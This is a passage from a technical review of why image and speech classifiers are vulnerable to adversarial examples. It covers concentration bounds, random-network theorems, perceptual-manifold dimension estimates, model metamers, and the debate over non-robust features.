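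For L∞ budgets below 1, the cube theorem in this form gives essentially no guarantee that adversarial examples exist. Some sets nearly match its bound, so this weakness is not an artefact of the proof. The theorem also doesn't apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know", though an attacker can then perturb images to produce that answer.

Human vision is the clearest evidence that the theorem's premises fail for photographs. The theorem counts any change of label as an adversarial example, even when the right answer has changed too, so it applies to a person sorting pictures as much as to a network. A change too small to see cannot turn a clear photograph of a cat into a clear photograph of something else. But if the theorem's guarantee held for photographs at perturbation budgets that small, most photographs of cats would be that close to a picture people call by another name. At those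 budgets, U must therefore be too large for the theorem to guarantee adversarial examples.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that this only rescales the fundamental limit, since doubling the side length exactly doubles the L2 perturbation needed to fool every classifier. Ordinary networks nevertheless became more fragile on the enlarged digits, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks did on enlarged photographs, while adversarially trained ones followed the predicted doubling. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost as many inputs (3,072 against 3,136) and the same number of classes (ten). The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of photographs, which lowers U, and called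 the question in their title "ill-posed", since the limit depends on the data, the budget and the norm.

### Measuring the limit for real images

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that wherever data concentrate strongly, any classifier with some error is vulnerable to small perturbations. Researchers can measure the resulting limit for a dataset by considering every set that contains at least, say, 1% of the data, expanding each by ε, and finding the expanded set that covers the least data. If that set covers 30% of the data, no classifier with an error rate of 1% or more can have a robust accuracy above 70%. This limit is called the dataset's *intrinsic robustness*.

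Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate this cap from samples and applied it to image benchmarks. In most settings they found that the cap was far above the robustness of the best models, so the geometry of the data would allow much better robustness than anyone had achieved. Prescott and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, obtained more accurate estimates by considering sets with one flat side. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that these estimates strengthened the earlier conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability of image classifiers.

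These estimates ignore labels, a problem the 2021 paper on label uncertainty set out to fix. The set that grows least may be one that no sensible classifier would get wrong, so the true cap could be lower than the estimate. Even so, the measurements suggest that the vulnerability comes more from the networks than from the images.

### Networks with random weights

The theorems about networks start with untrained models. If a linear model has d random weights of the usual starting size, about 1/√d, its weight vector has an L2 length of about 1. Most of the terms in its score cancel, so the score is roughly ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the input's L2 length. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so it is also about ‖x‖/√d. This is 1.8% of ‖x‖ for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.8% for one second of 16 kHz audio, where it corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio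 of about 42 dB.

Several groups have proved that deep random networks behave in much the same way. In 2020, Daniely and Shacham proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for ReLU networks with a fixed number of fully connected layers, each narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues, following work by Bubeck and colleagues, assumed only that no layer is exponentially wider than another, and showed that a single gradient step finds the perturbation. Montanari and Wu then removed the width condition.

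Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. The proof also uses concentration, here over rotations of the input. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so a network's score at x behaves like its score at a randomly rotated x. If positive and negative scores each occur for a substantial share of rotations, nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. The proof shows that a small perturbation exists but gives no method for finding it. In the worst case, the perturbation's size relative to the input shrinks with the square root of the number of *channels* (values per position), not of the total number of inputs. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the guarantee is weak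 for such images.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reached the rate of ‖x‖/√d with d as the total number of inputs, which is essentially the smallest possible. They also showed that one gradient step is enough. The proof, for a network that decides between two classes by the sign of its score, combines three facts that hold with high probability:

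1. The score at x is at most some constant a, however large the input.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

Following the gradient over that distance therefore moves the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, more than the change of a needed to flip its sign. The step has a fixed length while ‖x‖ grows with √d, so the step becomes tiny relative to the input as d increases. This proves, for one class of networks, that the first-order approximation holds far enough to reach the boundary.

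The conditions exclude most image classifiers in use. The activation function must be smooth, which rules out the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds there too. Channel counts must not grow too much from one layer to the next, and even the input needs a number of channels that grows with the logarithm of the number of positions, whereas image networks usually start with three channels and widen to dozens in the first layer. A more basic limit of this whole line of work is that it studies random networks, which have learned nothing. A random network's score is near zero for every input, so a small perturbation can reverse its answer, whereas training is meant to push those scores apart.

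### What gradient training prefers

In 2022 Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that in some settings training raises a network's scores without moving the decision boundary away from the data. They studied two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow tends towards networks that separate the examples by a fixed gap in score while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. In a linear model, the smallest weights that achieve this also put the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. In a two-layer network they need not, and in the settings studied gradient flow ends at a network open to small perturbations even though a robust network fitting the same data exists.

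As Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, the proof needs training inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so it covers only fairly small training sets. Frei and colleagues (2023) extended it to clustered data, but the cluster centres must still be nearly perpendicular. Photographs stored as positive pixel values are far from perpendicular. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied data confined to a flat subspace of the input space. Each training update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. These leftover weights keep the network sensitive to small perturbations perpendicular to the subspace.

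Gilmer and colleagues found that training can make a robust model vulnerable. They started their ellipsoid network from a solution that classified every point on the two spheres correctly, then continued training it. The average loss on test points kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and adversarial examples had appeared after 1,000 steps. A network can lower the standard training loss by becoming more confident on typical points, even if it then misclassifies a few rare ones.

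### Reading too little of the input

Gao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tried to explain adversarial examples by how much of the input a network uses. They compared networks with the best possible classifier, which for their data assigns an input to the nearest known example.

Their simplest theorem has d random points in d dimensions, each a class of its own. With d = 3,072, any two points are about 78 apart, so the nearest-example rule tolerates any perturbation up to about 39. A network that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for all the others on these points is much less robust. In the linear case, the weights for one class must be perpendicular to the other 3,071 points, which leaves only one possible direction. The example for that class has a length of about 55, but its component along that direction is only about 1. A perturbation of a few units therefore changes the answer,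 however large d is, and the network has about 1/√d of the best possible robustness. The network reduces a difference spread over thousands of components to a single one, which Gao and colleagues call *feature compression*. Xie, Yi and colleagues had proposed a more abstract version of the idea in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019).

Another theorem covers 2^d data points in two classes, but again for linear networks. The network is less robust than a nearest-example rule, but that rule would have to compare an input with all 2^d points, so a practical classifier could not easily match its robustness.

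For non-linear networks, Gao and colleagues offer a geometric argument. A straight line from an image to the closest example of another class makes an angle θ with the gradient of the gap between the two classes' scores. Moving along the line closes the gap cos θ times as fast as moving along the gradient. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the adversarial path along the gradient reaches the decision boundary in about cos θ times the distance needed along the line. If the gradient points in a random direction relative to the line, cos θ is about 1/√d, as it is for random noise.

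They checked this on a few images. For five MNIST 7s, they blanked out part of the upper stroke until the network classified the image as a 1, and took half the L2 distance between the two pictures as the change a person would need. The perturbation that fooled the network was between 25% and 82% of that size. The cosine at the original image should have predicted these ratios, but it was between 0.22 and 0.33, less than half the measured ratio in four of the five cases. Averaging the gradient along the whole line gave a better prediction, which was close in four cases. For four ImageNet photographs of English springers, the perturbations that made a large network answer "Afghan hound" were 6% to 8% of half the distance to the closest Afghan hound photograph, and the predictions were 3% to 8%. These perturbations are small, but much larger than 1/√d, which would be under 0.3%. The benchmark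 is also too large, because the closest photograph in a collection is not the closest possible picture of an Afghan hound.

These results don't justify the phrase "root cause". A small cosine nearly restates fragility. If the boundary is near an image while the closest example of another class is far away, and the gradient is about as long on both routes, then the cosine has to be small. The remaining question is why training produces gradients that point so far away from the differences between classes. The linear theorems obtain such gradients by requiring exact outputs on every example. The experiments did not test whether reducing compression in a network improves robustness. The same group's short conference abstract has a more defensible title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

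### Concentrating the weights

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) does report an intervention, on another kind of compression. A network is easier to prune when most of the magnitude of its weights is concentrated in a few neurons, or in a few directions in each layer. Suppose that a layer stretches its input along 100 perpendicular directions, and that the squares of the 100 stretching factors add up to 100. If all the factors are equal, each is 1, and the layer does not amplify any perturbation. If only four factors are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 5, and a perturbation along any of those directions grows fivefold. The paper proves upper bounds on a network's sensitivity to perturbations. The bound for L2 budgets rises as the weights concentrate in fewer directions, and the bound for L∞ budgets rises as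 they concentrate in fewer neurons.

To test the effect, they trained networks with a penalty that made the weights more concentrated, and in the simpler networks they held the overall size of the weights constant. As concentration rose, accuracy under attack fell sharply. They traced the mechanism in a small MNIST network, where greater concentration made the perturbations line up more closely with the layer's dominant directions and shift the internal representation by a larger proportion of its size. Robustness also fell in larger convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the gap between concentrated and ordinary networks. Concentration also made networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, whereas larger weights without concentration made them more vulnerable only to perturbations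 designed for one image.

The theorem is less precise than the experiments. For the layer with four equal directions, its bound is 25, five times the true amplification. A high upper bound on sensitivity does not prove that a network is sensitive near real inputs, and Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on worst cases over the whole input space as a limitation. Earlier studies disagree about how pruning affects robustness, and some found that moderate sparsity improves it.

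The intervention shows that concentrating the weights makes a network more fragile, but not that ordinary networks are fragile for this reason. For networks that were not adversarially trained from the start, Barsbey and colleagues cut the usual perturbation budgets to a quarter so that differences would be visible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, 2025) points to a form of compression that needs no pruning penalty, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

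## The inputs a model accepts compared with what people recognise

The arguments so far concern the distance from a real input to the nearest decision boundary. Salvatore and colleagues studied the region beyond that boundary. They considered every possible combination of pixel values in a small colour image, and compared those a network confidently labels "cat" with those people would call cats. They concluded that the network's set is vastly larger, so large that any image, whatever it shows, lies close to it. On this account, an adversarial perturbation only has to move an image a short distance to reach that set.

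### Collecting everything a network calls a cat

They call the region a *perceptual manifold*. For a class c, it contains every image x, with all pixel values between 0 and 1, for which the network's probability p(c | x) exceeds a threshold p₀, set to 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. The set is too large to list, so they sampled it with a variant of projected gradient descent that targets class c and has no limit on how far the image can change. Each search starts from pure noise, with each pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and follows the gradient that raises log p(c | x) while keeping all values in that range. When the probability passes p₀, the image becomes one sample.

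For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the results still look like noise to a person, although the network classifies them as a cat or a truck with more than 90% confidence.

Salvatore and colleagues then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill, using up to a million of them and two different measures. The *participation ratio* starts from the samples' covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D give the amount of variance along D perpendicular directions:

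d_PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, the ratio is k. If three directions have variances of 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The *two-nearest-neighbour* method estimates the dimension d of a surface from the distances between samples on it. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. This ratio exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), so the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first for 83% of samples in two dimensions, but for only 15% in 20 dimensions. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with d, so it gives only a lower bound when d is large.

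| Network | Numbers in the input | Participation ratio of accepted inputs | Participation ratio of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour-based estimate of dimension is also much higher for the CIFAR-10 network (at least 500) than for photographs (about 20). Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call this gap *exponential misalignment*, meaning that the network accepts as cats exponentially many images that no person would.

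CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has no fixed list of classes. It scores a match by the cosine similarity between a vector computed from the image and one computed from the text. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as accepted when its similarity to a prompt reached 0.6. They tried ordinary prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters. The sets of images accepted for these prompts had statistically indistinguishable dimensions, and every sampled image looked like noise.

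### What the starting noise contributes

A set of this kind has full dimension in the strict sense almost by definition. If a network assigns 95% confidence to one image, it will assign more than 90% to every image close enough to it, in all 3,072 directions. The same holds for the images a person would call a cat. The participation ratio therefore describes how one collection of samples spreads out, which depends on where the search started. Here it started from noise whose 3,072 values vary independently, so the participation ratio was already 3,072 at the outset.

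Finite sampling lowers the measured ratio slightly. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that sample size and true dimension combine roughly like resistors in parallel. When every pixel is measured, their rule becomes

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true ratio).

A million images of pure noise would give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. These are almost exactly the figures that Salvatore and colleagues report for the accepted inputs of their standard networks. (The CLIP figure of over 135,000 is higher than a million independent noise images should give, so this arithmetic does not account for it.)

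A standard network accepted the noise after the search had changed it only slightly, so the samples kept the noise's dimension. Their power spectrum was as flat as that of white noise. The short distance shows that the network will accept almost any noise image as a cat after a tiny change. This is a serious failure, but the dimension adds little evidence of it. Salvatore and colleagues also ran the search from photographs and found a slightly shorter distance than from noise, but they did not estimate the dimension of the resulting samples. If a few small steps turn a photograph into an accepted "truck", a collection of such images would presumably have a participation ratio close to that of the photographs.

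The CLIP results raise a similar doubt. CLIP assigns a vector to any string of letters, so a search can move noise towards the vector for a nonsense string as well as for a real word. The figures are equal for both, which suggests that the measurement depends little on the concept. The similarity threshold is also about twice the 0.3 that a photograph typically scores against a simple description of it, so typical photographs of bedrooms fall outside CLIP's "bedroom" set.

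Another mismatch is that the comparison uses only a sample of photographs people have taken, whereas people also recognise cats in drawings, tinted prints and noisy pictures. This weakens the comparison less than it might seem to. For example, if a set of photographs has a participation ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel, adding clearly visible noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only to about 13, because the noise is spread thinly over the 3,072 directions.

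### Why a large set would be close to everything

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the accepted set with a solid ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions of image space and has no thickness in the others. They put its centre at a random point of the cube of possible images and asked how far a second random point is from it. Each coordinate of the two points differs with a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, the whole difference counts, which contributes (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the remaining d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. If R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes, the result is

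average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

They simulated this for D = 3,072 with half-axes between 6 and 30, chosen so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the volume they estimated for the standard network's set. The squared distance was about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids, close to the 512 between two random images, and fell to about 50 at full dimension. The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores how close its surface comes to the centre along the short axes. Solving for the nearest point exactly gives about 52, which agrees with the simulation.

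A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, which is still four times the largest L2 change that the usual 8/255 budget allows. The toy model gives the direction of the effect, but its distances are too large to match adversarial perturbations.

It also shows that dimension alone does not determine the distance. At full dimension the first term disappears, and the distance depends entirely on R. With half-axes of length 1, the squared distance would be about 468, nearly as large as for a set of few dimensions. The participation ratio does not reflect this difference, because shrinking a set evenly in every direction leaves the ratio unchanged.

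### Eighteen networks

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have accepted sets that have lower dimension and lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench: the standard one and 17 from research on adversarial training. Averaged over the ten classes, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from random noise to the accepted set rose from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

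One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, a few classes produced recognisable animals, with participation ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. Even in the most robust networks, the directions in which the samples varied most matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

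The correlation is clear, and none of the networks was trained to lower the dimension. But the two predictions are not independent. A search that ends near its starting noise returns something with the noise's dimension, which a longer search can lose. Both trends could therefore result from how far the search has to move in each network.

An obvious explanation for that property is that adversarial training produces smaller input gradients. Smaller gradients help a network resist small perturbations, and they also mean that noise needs a larger change before the network gives a confident answer. If this explanation is right, low dimension accompanies robustness but does not cause it.

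The fixed 90% threshold biases the comparison in the same direction. Robust networks typically give their correct answers on CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give 95% or more. The threshold therefore selects ordinary inputs for a standard network but extreme ones for a robust network, excluding most of the photographs the robust network classifies correctly. The search also needed added noise or momentum for some robust networks, and it never reached the threshold for two combinations of network and class. An experiment could test whether a lower dimension causes robustness by lowering the dimension without adversarial training and then measuring robust accuracy.

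An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), sampled differently and found a trend in the opposite direction. Fort, Cubuk, Ganguli and colleagues started from training photographs of other classes, took a random flat slice of image space through each one, and searched that slice for an image that the network would assign to the target class. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always meets a random plane but misses another random line, because the dimensions of the two objects must add up to at least three. Similarly, if slices need d dimensions to meet a region reliably, the region has about D − d dimensions, where D is the dimension of the whole image space. For CIFAR-10, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, so every class region had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions. The high figure therefore does not depend on starting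 from noise, although this method also gives higher values to regions that are close to the starting point.

In Fort and colleagues' experiments, better networks generally had higher-dimensional regions. Wider networks and networks trained on more data had higher-dimensional regions and coped better with random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which could not generalise at all, had lower-dimensional regions. The exception was averaging several networks, which raised accuracy but lowered dimension. The study did not measure robust accuracy, so it does not directly contradict the 18-network result, but it does show that a smaller region does not necessarily match human recognition more closely.

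The two studies also disagree about photographs. Fort and colleagues estimated the participation ratio of a CIFAR-10 class at about 260, while the later study estimated it at about 10. The lower figure is more plausible, because Fort and colleagues also found that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which means the ratio can't exceed about 121.

### Changing the picture without changing the output

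The claim that networks accept things people do not recognise can be tested without estimating any dimension. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for changes that alter the right answer but leave the network's output the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They call this failure *excessive invariance*. One image can show both failures. If a network calls a noisy-looking cat a dog, it is too sensitive to the change from the original cat photograph and not sensitive enough to the change from a dog photograph.

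Ordinary networks discard information from layer to layer, which makes it hard to find all the inputs that produce a given output. Jacobsen and colleagues built a reversible network that discards nothing and whose output is as long as its input. The first entries of the output are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers could therefore combine the scores from one image with the ignored entries from another and run the network backwards to get the image that produces exactly that combination.

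The resulting image looked like the one that had supplied the ignored entries. On ImageNet, the network gave pictures of quite different things exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 29.5%, slightly lower than the 30.43% of ResNet-18, a common standard. A gradient search on ResNet-152, a conventional network, also produced images with very different content and nearly identical scores.

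Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but does not require it to use every clue to the label. A second classifier trained only on the entries the original ignored did even better than the original, so those entries still held plenty of information about the label. To demonstrate the effect, they added to each MNIST digit a single pixel whose position indicated the label. A conventional network classified the training images perfectly, then got 73.8% of test digits wrong when the pixel was missing. Their alternative loss penalises any information about the label in the ignored entries. It cut the reversible network's error on this test from 57.09% to 34.73%, and recombined digits then changed in style but kept their identity.

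These images could differ from the original by any amount, but Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) limited the size of the change in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took MNIST digits and moved each towards the closest training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts. They asked people to label the results and counted a change as successful when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. With an L∞ limit of 0.4, an automatic method changed the human label for 37% of digits, and hand-made changes did so for 88%.

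Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits, some automatically and some by hand, to make them look like other digits while staying within a perturbation budget of 0.4. They gave these images to a network mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change within that budget. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automatic images and 12% of the hand-made ones, because its answers stayed fixed, as the guarantee required, while the digits people saw changed. More robust networks disagreed with people more often, which is a problem for any account that equates robustness with human-like perception. However, a budget of 0.4 is very large, and the team chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained networks to withstand perturbations of that size.

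### Metamers for eyes and ears

Colour scientists call two physically different lights *metamers* if they produce the same response in the eye and so look identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them. They chose a natural image or sound and recorded the activations it produced at one stage of a network. They then adjusted white noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. In a network that passes signals only forwards, a match at one stage carries through to all later ones, so the network also gives the metamer the same label as the original. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural inputs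 matched each other, and if the network gave both the same label.

The vision experiments used ten networks that recognise objects. They tested metamers, which are images generated to produce nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at a chosen stage of a network. People saw each picture briefly and chose one of 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people identified them. People's accuracy fell from stage to stage and was close to chance (one in 16) for the last stages. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the natural photographs.

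For hearing, Feather and colleagues trained two networks to recognise words from a *cochleagram*, a representation of sound energy over time and frequency modelled on the inner ear. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips and typed the middle word, choosing from a list of 793. Their recognition fell sharply in the same way, and clips from late stages sounded like noise to them, though the networks still recognised the words. Even with an input modelled on the ear, the networks treated sounds as equivalent that people did not.

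Training without labels did not fix the problem, and neither did training on images with scrambled textures, which was meant to make networks rely more on shape. The search again began from noise, but that matters less here than it did for the dimension estimates, because a single unrecognisable sound with the right activations proves that the network treats it as speech. It is harder to establish how typical such sounds are, though changing the search procedure did not make them recognisable. Nobody can run the same search on a person, so we cannot check directly whether a person also treats some inputs as equivalent that others would not.

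Adversarial training made both image and sound metamers easier for people to recognise, but training on random perturbations did not. In the speech networks, adversarial training generally helped more when the perturbations were applied to the cochleagram rather than the raw waveform. Late-stage metamers from every network tested were still harder to recognise than natural images and sounds.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction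 in resolution, and the other began with a stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often. Salvatore and colleagues' recognisable deer and dogs come from the most robust networks, but they judged those samples by eye and did not run a recognition experiment.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and their accuracy closely tracked people's. Much of what a network accepts but people cannot recognise is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, finding that metamers from late layers of single networks, including a vision transformer, were unrecognisable. Optimising one image against several networks in turn made it easier to recognise, because the image no longer depended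 on the quirks of one network.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations made to fool one network can also fool another that learned from entirely different images. Quirks peculiar to the first network could not cause this, so the two networks must share a weakness.

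## Predictive patterns in the data that people do not use

The shared weakness may come from the data. Two networks trained on different photographs of cats may both learn patterns that reliably accompany the label "cat" but that people never notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary networks rely on such patterns because these improve accuracy, and that an adversarial perturbation works by reversing them.

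### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a *feature* as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-*useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-*robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

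E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful *non-robust* feature passes the first test for some ρ clearly above zero, but its correlation under the worst perturbation is negative.

Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 numbers is on average 0.02 higher than usual in one class and 0.02 lower in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. A single number is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all of them predicts it with about one error in 200,000 images and has a correlation of 0.98 with the label. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation to shift every number by 0.031 toward the other class, which more than cancels the 0.02 difference from the usual value. The correlation then falls to about −0.55, and the average indicates the wrong class more than 99% of the time.

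Ordinary training rewards a network for using any correlation with the label, even one that a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this effect in two classes of normally distributed data. Suppose the class centres are at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the data have a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. A classifier that uses only the first direction is right 84% of the time, and its boundary is 1 unit from each centre. The most accurate classifier gives the second direction 40 times as much weight as the first. It is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.125 units from each centre.

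This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, except that their boundary tilts to fit chance patterns in the training data. Here the narrow direction carries real information about the class, so more data would not make the classifier ignore it.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

To test whether the data matter, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but not the training method. For each training image, they recorded the activations of the last layer before the class scores in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They then took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They added the result to a new training set with the first image's label. Features that the network did not use stayed as they were in the random image, so they no longer predicted the label.

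An ordinary network trained on these rebuilt images was somewhat robust on the original test set, although its training included no adversarial examples. A network trained on a control set, rebuilt in the same way from an ordinary network's activations, had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
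|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The robustness is partial and fades quickly as the perturbation budget grows. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L∞ budgets and got a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. Adversarial training kept 61.6% at the larger budget. Most of the perturbations that succeeded at 8/255 also affected separately trained copies of the network, which they took as a sign that the network was again using non-robust features. They argue that patterns people can recognise are built partly from fine patterns that also predict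 the label, so rebuilding the images cannot separate the two. The experiment therefore supports the claim that data influence robustness, but it does not show that a training set can be cleaned of non-robust features.

### Training on labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, every training image carried a label that looked wrong. Ilyas and colleagues went through the training set as follows:

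1. Take an image x with its correct label y, and choose another label t.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify x as t. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5, or a little over two grey levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the image.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label t.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images, and test it on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

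In one version, the label t was random. In the other, t was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". A person who learned from the second version would call every cat a deer and get every test image wrong.

The new networks did far better than that. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, accuracy on the unmodified test images was 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with next-class labels. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it was 87.9% and 64.4%. (Networks trained on the correctly labelled originals scored 95.3% and 96.6%.)

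A second network learned something about real cats from adversarial perturbations, so the perturbations cannot be meaningless quirks of one network. The next-class result was the more surprising one, because the new network could have reached a perfect training score by always answering with the class after the one visible in the image, such as "deer" for a cat. It followed that rule on only 16.2% of test images and gave the correct class on 43.7%.

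As a control, Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, whose answers seldom change under such small perturbations. A network then trained on these images, each labelled as the class after its true one, predicted the correct class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%.

### Features that leak, and perturbations with no features

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited other researchers to examine these results and published six comments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, rewrote the relabelling experiment from scratch and reproduced its results, so the disagreement was about what the results mean.

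Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random-label version. Suppose one robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the label, but the perturbation moves it 0.1 towards the label, creating a weak correlation that a network can learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that were provably robust to small perturbations, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. A more flexible model might extract more, so this is a lower bound. With next-class labels, the same features gave only 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the animal in the image pushes the feature the wrong way by 1 and the perturbation recovers only 0.1 of that. The next-class result is therefore the one that supports the claim that networks learn from non-robust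 features, even though its accuracy is lower.

Goh also questioned the definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), he showed that adding a useless, easily reversed term to a robust feature can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust partner that agrees with it on all natural data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their formulas allow such cases, but pointed out that the relabelling result rules them out as an explanation. If a perturbation had reversed only the useless term, the new network would have learned the robust part with the wrong label and failed on real images.

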